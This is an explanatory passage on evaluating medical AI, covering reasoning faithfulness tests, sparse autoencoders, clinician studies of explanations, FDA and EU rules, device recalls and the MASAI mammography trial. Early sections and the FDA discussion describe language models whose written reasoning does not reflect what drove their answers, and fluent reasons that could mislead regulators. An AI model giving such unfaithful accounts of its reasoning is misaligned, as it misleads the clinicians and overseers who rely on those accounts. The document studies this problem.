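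Another way to test a model's written reasoning is to remove parts of it. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) describes such a test on 100 medical exam questions. After a model answers and writes its reasoning, testers black out one step at a time and ask again. A step counts as causal if the answer changes. In a test of this design by Afolabi and colleagues, reported in *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), only about 10% of the steps were causal. Removing a step improved the prediction about as often as it harmed it.

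The 10% figure probably understates how much the model used its written reasoning. Suppose the model writes that a patient has low blood pressure and high lactate, either of which would be enough to suggest sepsis. Removing one leaves the other, so neither counts as causal, although the model may have used both. It is harder to explain why removing steps improved answers about as often as it harmed them. If the answers depended on the steps, removing steps should mostly have made the answers worse.

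Developers have since replaced the models in the hint tests, and newer ones may do better. *Lie to Me* (2026) mentions an earlier test in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, though that test used only one kind of hint. Barez and colleagues also cite a warning that hint tests can exaggerate the problem. Hospitals should worry more about how many developers ignore the problem. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers about chains of thought, and it classified 14 of the 35 medical ones as relying on the chain of thought as a true account of the model's reasoning.

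Reviewers can still find errors by reading a model's written reasoning. If a patient types that she weighs 110 pounds and the model writes 110 kg, that is an error whether or not it affected the answer. But sensible reasoning doesn't show that the answer was unaffected by information the model shouldn't have used, such as the patient's own guess at the diagnosis.

### Looking inside the network

The analysis that found the model working backwards used its internal numbers instead of its text. A layer of a network may contain thousands of numbers for each input, and a single number rarely has a clear meaning because the network spreads each pattern over many. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's numbers as a sum of a few patterns from a long list. *PSF-Med* (2026) studied why a medical model's answers change when someone rewords the question, using a sparse autoencoder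 with about 16,000 patterns, of which about 77 were active at a time.

Suppose one pattern in the X-ray reader is active whenever the image contains a chest drain. Developers can set that pattern to zero and run the rest of the network. If the predicted probability of a collapsed lung falls from 90% to 30%, the network was relying on the drain. This is stronger evidence than a heat map because it is an experiment on the network itself.

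This work is at an early stage for medical images. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) examines whether patterns with an anatomical or clinical meaning emerge in models trained without labels. *MedSAE* (Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to a model trained on chest X-rays and reports, and found the patterns easier to interpret than the model's raw numbers. Another AI model was used to name the patterns. If it named a pattern "collapsed lung" when the pattern responds to chest drains, the name would hide the fault developers were looking for. The list of patterns may also lack one for a rare disease, and nobody has shown how to tell when the list is complete.

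### Do explanations help clinicians catch errors?

Even a faithful explanation may not help the person who reads it. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians judged written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, whose possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. They then saw predictions from a standard AI in some cases and from a deliberately biased one in others. Half also saw explanations that marked areas of the chest X-ray.

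| AI | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered about two of the 11 points that clinicians lost to the biased AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The margin of error runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a modest benefit is possible. But even with a gain of 7.2 points, clinicians would have done about four points worse than with no AI.

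The explanations did reveal the fault. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80. A developer who saw bones highlighted in many images of a lung disease would have investigated, but clinicians who each saw a few cases did not conclude that the model was faulty. The explanations that failed to alert clinicians would therefore have worked well in an audit.

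This experiment shows only that explanations were a poor safeguard, though writers sometimes cite it as proof that explanations do harm. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), which favours verification over explanation, mentions the fall of 9.1 points with explanations but leaves out the larger fall without them.

Newer results are similarly mixed. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, a model's predictions reduced clinicians' errors, but adding explanations did not significantly change how much they relied on or trusted the model. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) gave people visual puzzles and showed them an AI's answer, then an explanation. When the AI was wrong, 34% of their answers were correct both before and after they saw the explanation. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*,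 a review, found that clinicians' attitudes to AI and the correctness of its advice had more consistent effects than explanations did. By contrast, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* cites a study in which explanations helped clinicians accept right advice and reject wrong advice.

How much an explanation helps seems to depend on its format and its reader. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes a study in which explanations that pointed to features of the image in question improved radiologists' accuracy more than explanations that used typical examples. It also mentions research in which less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations and experts did not benefit significantly. However, *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reports skin-diagnosis experiments in which explanations increased automation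 bias among lay participants, while experienced doctors were better at resisting wrong advice. People with less expertise may therefore benefit most from good explanations but also be most easily misled by bad ones.

The maker of an AI system can test whether clinicians respond to the content of an explanation or just to its presence. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes one such test. In ten cases, researchers shuffled the facts and contributions in the explanations for a recommended insulin dose, then showed them to clinicians without disclosing the change. If clinicians are as confident with shuffled explanations as with real ones, the explanations aren't helping them judge the dose. Ten cases are too few to settle this, but a hospital could run the same test on many more.

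### Readable models or tested ones

These disappointing results have led people to opposite conclusions. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that trying to explain opaque models is likely to perpetuate bad practice and can cause great harm, and that developers should build readable models from the start. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) questions whether high-stakes decisions ever need an opaque model. One good argument for this position is that an explanation that matched the opaque model on every patient would itself be a readable model, which the hospital could use instead. Any simpler explanation must sometimes be wrong.

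In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam share Rudin's distrust of explanations added afterwards, at least for decisions about individual patients. But they would accept an opaque model if thorough testing showed that it worked. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report on a talk by Ghassemi, says that people should still use explanations to audit and monitor AI systems for flaws and biases. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* warns regulators against requiring explanations, because for opaque models these would in practice be approximations made after the fact.

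Others defend the approximations. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) answer the critics in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that the approximations can still improve users' working knowledge of a system, make clinicians and AI more accurate together, and help clinicians justify their decisions. The experiments so far only weakly support the claim about accuracy. Helping clinicians justify decisions is a doubtful benefit unless the explanation is faithful, because an unfaithful one lets them give a convincing reason that isn't the real one.

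Much of the dispute turns on whether readable models are less accurate. On Caruana's data, they weren't:

| Model | Readable? | AUC for death from pneumonia | AUC for return to hospital within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model with pairs of facts | Yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | No | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | No | 0.849 | 0.784 |

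*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* adds that the additive model was as accurate as the best neural networks from the 1990s. In another set of pneumonia records from that project, a neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression scored 0.77. A crude readable model can therefore be much less accurate than a neural network, but a better readable model may close the gap.

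These comparisons all use tables of named facts. The pneumonia records, for example, include whether the chest X-ray shows a collapsed lung, so somebody had already read the X-ray. A model that reads the image itself starts from millions of pixels, and a graph for each pixel would explain nothing. Rudin thinks that readable models could replace opaque ones in computer vision too, and networks like MedicalPatchNet are a step in that direction. But a reader who knows which patch of the lung raised the score still doesn't know what the network found there. The maker of a dosing model or a sepsis score should have to show that a readable model does worse before using an opaque one, but that rule wouldn't be reasonable yet for models that read X-rays.

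Where there is a real gap in accuracy, choosing the readable model means that some patients get a wrong diagnosis who would have got a right one. Some ethicists consider a blanket preference for readable models a deadly mistake for that reason. Others reply that patients benefit from the decisions clinicians make, not from the accuracy of the model alone. Suppose an opaque model is wrong in 10% of cases and clinicians catch a tenth of its errors, while a readable one is wrong in 12% and they catch four tenths. The errors that reach patients are then

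opaque: 0.10 × 0.9 = 9%

readable: 0.12 × 0.6 = 7.2%

The reply is sound in principle, but the numbers are invented, and the experiments above give little reason to expect clinicians to catch four times the share of errors. A hospital would have to measure whether they do.

### Aspirin, lithium and doctors

Critics of compulsory explanation also point out that medicine has always used treatments it couldn't explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers are still unsure why lithium steadies people's moods. Convincing explanations have done harm. Surgeons long preferred to remove the whole breast and surrounding tissue because of a theory about how cancer returns, until trials showed the theory was wrong. Doctors can't always say how they reached a judgement, and the reasons they give afterwards may not be the real ones.

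Aspirin was used long before anyone could explain how it worked, so the lack of an explanation isn't enough to rule out using AI. But people accept unexplained drugs because randomised trials show what happens to patients who take them compared with similar patients who don't. An AI X-ray reader's sensitivity, measured on old X-rays, is much weaker evidence. A drug trial's result also holds up fairly well elsewhere, because a tablet contains the same molecule in every hospital and human kidneys change slowly. The X-ray reader's accuracy can change when a hospital buys a new scanner.

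Doctors are a closer comparison, but a colleague can ask a doctor a follow-up question and get an answer that draws on years of practice with similar patients. Blackman reviews the arguments on both sides and concludes that the case is compelling against opaque systems that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. This seems about right, provided that the person supervising the system can check the result another way, such as by looking at the X-ray.

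### Which explanations are ready

By the three conditions applied to proofs and uncertainty estimates, none of the methods for explaining opaque models is ready for any purpose.

| Method | Finding faults before release | Judging one case | Giving reasons afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | Supporting evidence, if the map changes when the network does | Research | Research |
| Shapley values | Supporting evidence | Research | Supporting evidence about the model, not the illness |
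| Small readable models | Ready | Supporting evidence | Ready |
| Written reasoning | Supporting evidence | Research | Research |
| Analysis of internal patterns | Research | Research | Research |

Small readable models are worth using because the explanation is the calculation itself. Doctors have long used simple risk scores. If the opioid pump's dosing model were a sum of graphs, an inspector could check that worse kidney function never raises the dose by looking at the kidney-function curve and any charts that combine kidney function with something else. The maker would need a solver to prove the same thing for the neural network. A model with 56 graphs is harder to check than a score with five items, and an inspector could easily overlook a bad graph. The verdict on readable models is lower for judging a single case because the experiments with clinicians mostly tested explanations of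 opaque models, so there is little evidence that people catch more errors with a readable one.

A patient who asks why he got a certain dose can get an exact answer if the model is readable, but only an estimate of which facts affected the output if it is opaque. That estimate may still be useful. *Designing AI tools to advance health equity* mentions tools that list a patient's individual risk factors for a clot in the lung, which helps clinicians explain the result to him. The clinician should tell him that the model used these facts and that they may not be the causes of his illness.

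If the hospital has kept the inputs and the exact version of the model, an investigator can rerun the case, which is better than reading an explanation. For example, she can correct the patient's weight from 110 kg to 50 kg. If the dose changes, she has found a cause without having to interpret the network.

Heat maps and written reasoning would move up in the middle column if a trial showed that clinicians who see them reject more wrong outputs without rejecting more correct ones. The trial would have to use the product's natural errors, at roughly the rate they occur in practice. For an AI X-ray reader that is wrong once in 1,000 images, the trial would have to be very large or plant cases in the radiologists' normal queue.

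## Whether medical AI faces a higher or lower bar in practice

Before relying on an AI X-ray reader, a careful hospital would want the maker to have tested it on each important group of patients, tried it with radiologists and planned how to monitor it. American law requires much less. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined the 903 AI devices on the FDA's list at the end of August 2024. Of these, 877 (97.1%) had 510(k) clearance, which is based on equivalence to an existing device, and only two had premarket approval.

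Makers of infusion pumps and other conventional devices mostly take the same route, so the legal bar is the same. The bar in practice may be a little lower for AI, because equivalence is weaker evidence about a learned component. Two AI systems for reading X-rays can have the same purpose and similar scores yet miss problems in different patients, whereas two pumps that apply the same dose limit block the same doses. Windecker and colleagues add that makers may claim equivalence even to a device that its manufacturer has voluntarily recalled.

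### Software that escapes device rules

Some hospital software needs no clearance. In 2016 Congress removed several kinds of medical software from the legal definition of a device, including some decision support software, which helps clinicians choose a diagnosis or treatment. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding FDA guidance published on 6 January and reissued on 29 January, explains which decision support software the agency considers a device.

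Software has to meet four conditions to be exempt. Two law firm summaries, Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), describe them. The table applies the conditions to two programs that recommend opioid doses to a doctor, one using the hospital's old formula and the other a neural network.

| Condition | Formula | Neural network |
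|---|---|---|
| It doesn't analyse a medical image or a signal such as a heart tracing | Met, if staff enter the age, weight and blood results | Met, with the same inputs |
| It displays or analyses medical information | Met | Met |
| It gives a clinician recommendations, not orders | Met, if the doctor decides | Met, if the doctor decides |
| The clinician can review the basis of a recommendation and need not rely mainly on the software | Met, since she can redo the sum | Doubtful |

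The X-ray reader can't be exempt because it analyses images, and the chat assistant can't be exempt because it advises patients. Exemption also depends on how soon the predicted event would occur. According to Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*, software that estimates future heart risk from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and laboratory results can be exempt, but software that predicts an imminent event is a device. Software that predicts a patient will develop sepsis within hours is therefore probably a device.

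The main change in 2026 concerns software that recommends a single option. Under the 2022 guidance, such software was a device, and a program had to offer the clinician a list or complete information to be exempt. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) explains that the FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says the FDA has kept its overall approach. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* calls the FDA's recent activity a significant shift, partly because the agency also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software on 7 January. The change to the exemption is small, but both steps reduce what the FDA asks of makers.

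The condition about reviewing the basis of a recommendation is one of the few ways American rules are stricter for AI. National Law Review advises companies to expect regulation if their software obscures its logic. That seems reasonable, since a doctor can catch a mistake in a formula by checking the arithmetic. But a language model could appear to meet the condition by giving fluent reasons, even if they had little to do with its answer. If the FDA accepted those reasons, the software would be exempt, its maker would not submit evidence to the agency, and the hospital would have to find the model's errors itself.

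### Europe's extra rules for AI

The European Union regulates more of this software. Under its 2017 regulation on medical devices, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment belongs at least in class IIa, and in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. Makers of software in class IIa or above need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to inspect products. The rule applies to both hand-written and learned software, so a dosing formula that is exempt in the United States could need an assessment in Europe.

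The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply only to AI. An AI medical device that needs a notified body's assessment counts as high-risk, and its maker must also meet requirements on training data, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. These duties were due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but the EU has postponed the date to 2 August 2028. For high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as triage of emergency patients, it moved the date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

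Europe will then have a higher bar for AI than for conventional software, at least on paper. Researchers will find it hard to tell whether the extra duties improve the evidence. Windecker and colleagues note that Europe has no public list of AI devices with the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU rules, so researchers can't count the clinical studies of these devices the way they have in the United States.

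### How much clinical evidence AI devices have

Windecker's team read the FDA's public summary of each device to see whether the maker had tested it in a clinical study:

| Public summary | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a clinical study | 505 | 55.9% |
| States that there was none | 218 | 24.1% |
| Doesn't say | 180 | 19.9% |

Of these 505 studies, at least 193 used old records, 41 followed new patients without randomising them, and only 12 were identified as randomised trials. The summaries didn't give the design of the other 259. Fewer than a third of the studies had separate results for men and women, and fewer than a quarter had them for different ages. If a summary didn't separate results by sex, a reviewer could not tell from it whether the device missed more disease in women.

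Accuracy studies also don't show whether patients do better. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials of every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They followed links from the FDA's summaries to the public register ClinicalTrials.gov and searched the medical literature. They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) to a registered trial, and researchers had posted results for 12 of these. Only three trials had a main measure that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or readmission to hospital. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices and three of the trials.

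These counts are minimums. Windecker's team found 53 randomised or other prospective studies in a list two-thirds as long. None of Abulibdeh's 34 trials is known to have run solely in one country outside the United States, so they appear to leave out MASAI, a large Swedish trial of FDA-cleared mammography software. Makers may also have done studies that they never registered or published.

The paper has no comparison group of conventional devices, which it lists as a limitation, so it can't establish that regulators are especially lenient with AI, as its title suggests. Most conventional devices also reach the market without a trial of patient outcomes. The numbers show that AI devices face a much lower bar than new drugs, which need clinical trials before approval, but not that they face a lower bar than conventional devices such as infusion pumps.

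### What recalls can show

Recalls might reveal whether this thin evidence leads to harm. A maker recalls a device by removing it from the market or correcting it because it breaks the FDA's rules. Two studies examined whether AI devices without clinical evidence are recalled more often:

| | Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* | Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* |
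|---|---|---|
| Devices | 950 | 903 |
| Recalled | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Adjusted link with missing evidence | Odds of recall 2.8 times as high without validation (range 1.6 to 4.7) | Rate of recall 1.39 times as high if the record doesn't say whether there was a study (range 0.84 to 3.52) |

The studies cover largely the same devices, so they are not independent, yet they differ on how strong the link is. In the raw data of Ren and colleagues, makers recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of devices with one, a threefold difference. But they also recalled 12% of devices that include hardware and only 2% of those that are purely software. Suppose that 60% of the devices without a study include hardware, compared with 10% of those with a study. Even if studies made no difference, the recall rates would be

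without a study: 0.6 × 12% + 0.4 × 2% = 8%

with a study: 0.1 × 12% + 0.9 × 2% = 3%

The 60% and 10% are invented figures that illustrate how hardware alone could produce such a gap. Ren's team adjusted for hardware and found a weak link that chance could explain. Lee and colleagues adjusted for the type of company, the year of clearance and the medical specialty, but not for hardware. The link between missing evidence and recalls is therefore plausible but unproven.

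Lee's team also found that 43% of recalls came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. Part of the difference may arise because many AI devices are new, so their later recalls haven't happened yet. For example, if devices are equally likely to be recalled in each of their first ten years, researchers who follow them for ten years will find 10% of recalls in the first year, but researchers who follow them for only two years will find 50%. After accounting for this, Lee's team found that 3.4% of AI devices had a recall in their first year, and about 1.5% a year in the next two. AI recalls do come early, but nobody has made the same calculation for similar conventional devices.

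Only one of these studies compares AI devices with other devices. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, counted 162 recalls for 878 AI devices and 43,100 for 167,864 other 510(k) devices. That is about 18 recalls per 100 AI devices and 26 per 100 others. The other devices have had longer to accumulate recalls, so the lower rate doesn't show that AI devices are safer. The study was designed to compare the causes of recalls. Software problems caused 46% of the AI recalls and 9% of the others, a difference to be expected because most AI devices consist entirely of software. The FDA's category "software design" doesn't distinguish a model's wrong prediction from an ordinary coding error.

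Even a perfect comparison of recalls would miss the faults that most concern critics of AI. A maker can recall a device only after somebody notices a defect, and a gradual fall in sensitivity may go unnoticed for years. A maker that monitors its product closely may also recall it more often than a careless competitor. Public companies made 53% of the devices in Lee's study but accounted for 92% of recalls, perhaps because hospitals use their products more and so find more faults. Recall counts are a rough measure of known defects, and can't show whether AI or conventional software harms more patients.

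### A trial with 106,000 women

The MASAI trial is an example of much stronger evidence. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this standard reading or reading with AI. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

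The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, and *Augmentation or erosion?* presents them alongside the trial's earlier findings on detection and workload.

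| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group also had 44% less reading to do. The trial was designed to show that AI would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The rate with AI was 0.88 times that of standard reading, with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The top of that range is below the 1.20 limit, so the AI passed. The range also includes 1, so the trial doesn't prove that AI reduces interval cancers.

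The rise in sensitivity needs some care too. Sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found:

with AI: 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55) ≈ 80.5%

Sensitivity rose mainly because radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2. Some of the additional 1.2 per 1,000 may be slow cancers that the next screening would have caught in time, and some may never have caused illness. The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or how many women had treatment they didn't need.

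MASAI tested radiologists and AI working together rather than the model alone. In the Nottingham experiment, readers who saw the AI's results overlooked more of the cancers the AI had missed. If that also happened in Sweden, the trial's count of interval cancers already includes the harm, and that count was no worse than with two radiologists.

The result applies to one version of one product, Transpara 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared it with version 2.1 on data from Norway's screening programme. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, and the older one to 87.1%. That looks like an improvement, but it also means an update changes which women get a second radiologist. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research up to 2025, notes that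 only one trial, in one country and with one AI system, has shown an increase in detection, and calls for another in a second health system.

Some researchers want evidence of this kind for far more products. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose tests on varied patient data before clearance, a study of at least 500 new patients around the time of clearance, and a later trial of at least 2,000 that measures patient outcomes. Lee's team suggests that clearances could expire unless the maker supplies confirming data. These are sensible ideas, but a fixed number of patients suits some products badly. A trial of 2,000 might be plenty for a tool that affects a common outcome, but at MASAI's rates, 2,000 women would have about three interval cancers, far too few to compare two ways of reading mammograms.

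### The double-standard objection

People who find the calls for caution excessive can point out that nobody demands a trial with 106,000 patients for conventional software, and that such software has flaws too. Shaw (2026) notes in *Correctness, confidence, and context* that real specifications are often incomplete. She describes a computer that controlled a chemical reactor and was required to leave all "controlled variables" unchanged if a fault occurred. The engineers meant the temperature and pressure, but the programmers thought it meant settings such as the position of a valve. When a fault occurred just after the computer had opened the valve that let in more catalyst, the program followed the specification as the programmers understood it and left the valve open, and the reactor overheated.

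Conventional software can also fail on a huge scale. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty configuration file, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Hospitals, banks and airlines were among those affected, and Shaw cites an estimate of more than $5 billion in damage. The company found the flaw within hours, but staff had to restart many machines by hand, which took days. CrowdStrike had validated its last code release in February and regarded the new file as data. Critics worry that new training data can change an AI's behaviour without anyone changing its code, and here a data file changed the behaviour of conventional software in much the same way.

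For many patients, the alternative to medical AI is human care, which has a high error rate. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an estimate that 5.08% of American outpatients, or about 12 million adults a year, are diagnosed wrongly, late or not at all. By another estimate, diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable about 795,000 people in the United States each year. If an AI makes fewer errors than the care it replaces, a regulator who holds it back until it is nearly perfect leaves patients with the worse option.

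Testing takes time, and patients can die while it goes on. MASAI enrolled its first participants in April 2021 and published its final results in January 2026. Suppose a trial of a new tool would take two years. If the tool works, it saves 100 lives a year. If it doesn't, it costs 150 lives before anyone notices and withdraws it. With a probability p that it works, releasing it now saves more lives than it costs if

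200 × p > 150 × (1 − p)

which means p > 43%. If the trial always gave the right answer, waiting for it would cost lives on average whenever the tool was more likely than that to work. Better monitoring strengthens the case for early release. If hospitals noticed a bad tool after 50 deaths instead of 150, the threshold would fall to 20%.

This is a strong argument against requiring long trials for every product, but it depends on numbers that nobody has for most medical AI. An AI can prevent only some of the errors behind the 795,000 figure, and it may add others. Deaths from a bad tool are also hard to notice when a fall in sensitivity takes months to detect. The case for early release is strongest for tools whose errors are found quickly, and for patients who would otherwise get little or no care.

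### One scale for all software

Shaw proposes a way to avoid separate standards for AI and conventional software. She classifies software by the consequences of a failure and the degree of automation, since more automation makes it less likely that a person will notice a problem and step in. As either increases, developers need more confidence in the software, whether or not it contains AI. The FDA's discussion paper on generative devices suggests similar criteria, and Mondaq points out that the agency has applied such a framework to medical software before.

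Applied to the examples from the hospital, the scale might look like this:

| Use of the software | Result of an error | Would a person notice in time? | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printing appointment letters | A missed visit | Usually | Low |
| Moving urgent X-rays up a queue that a radiologist clears within two hours | A delay of up to two hours | Usually | Moderate |
| Removing X-rays that look normal from the queue | An untreated collapsed lung | Rarely | High |
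| Setting an opioid dose without a nurse | Death | Rarely | Very high |

Shaw warns that successful products tend to take on new responsibilities, and that they should require more confidence when they do. A hospital satisfied with an AI X-ray reader for sorting its queue would need much better evidence before letting it remove images.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a real example of this pattern, a system that screens for diabetic eye disease without a specialist checking its results. Its makers tested it on 900 people with diabetes before it reached the market, and it met the sensitivity and specificity targets they had agreed in advance.

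Shaw also wants developers to record where their confidence comes from. Each entry lists a property, its value, how credible the value is and its source. For the X-ray reader, one entry might be a miss rate below 1% for large collapses, with high credibility, from a test on 300 patients. Another might be a miss rate below 7.5% for patients without a chest drain, with low credibility, from a test on 40. A buyer could see which claim was weak, and could ask the maker of a conventional dose calculator for the same record.

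She hasn't yet specified how much evidence each level of confidence requires. She describes the catalogue of methods that developers would choose from as an open problem. The two axes also leave out how many people use a product, although a fault can do more damage in a program used by 1,000 hospitals than in one used by a single clinic.

### Why AI may need more evidence to meet the same standard

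AI and conventional software may need different tests to reach the same level of confidence. Shaw herself thinks that the statistical basis of language models can't support the firm assurances that safety engineering needs. That claim is too strong if it covers all learned components, since MASAI provided a useful statistical assurance about one. But an engineer who can read a dosing formula knows what dose it will give patients it was never tested on. Suppose a reviewer requires evidence equal to 300 patients without an error, and counts being able to read the formula as 200 of them. The formula then needs 100 test patients, while an opaque network needs all 300.

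The number 200 is a matter of judgement. Reviewers have often trusted conventional software too readily, as AECL's customers found. The formula may deserve no credit if nobody has checked it against real patients, or if it was written for adults and the ward treats newborns.

Shared errors are another reason for caution. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each choose a different tool, and each tool has a 1% chance of a serious flaw. About ten hospitals will have a flawed tool. If they all choose the same tool, there is a 99% chance that none is affected and a 1% chance that all 1,000 are. The average is still ten, but if all 1,000 are affected, patients can't go to an unaffected hospital and doctors can't check results against a different tool. Radiologists also share some blind spots because they learn from similar textbooks, but they are less alike than copies of one network.

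The CrowdStrike outage shows that this problem isn't unique to AI, so it justifies stricter standards for any product that many hospitals depend on. But faults in AI take longer to find. In the outage, everyone could see that the computers had crashed. If an update made an X-ray reader's sensitivity fall from 90% to 85%, the computers would keep running, and a hospital would need results from 316 ill patients to detect the change. Conventional software can also give wrong answers without crashing, but once engineers find the faulty line of code, they can usually work out which patients it affected.

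These replies justify more testing and closer monitoring of AI, but not a stricter target. A regulator who accepts one missed overdose in 10,000 from a dosing formula has no good reason to demand one in a million from a network that does the same job. If the network's maker has to show that the network meets the target, the hospital should also ask whether anyone has shown that the formula does.
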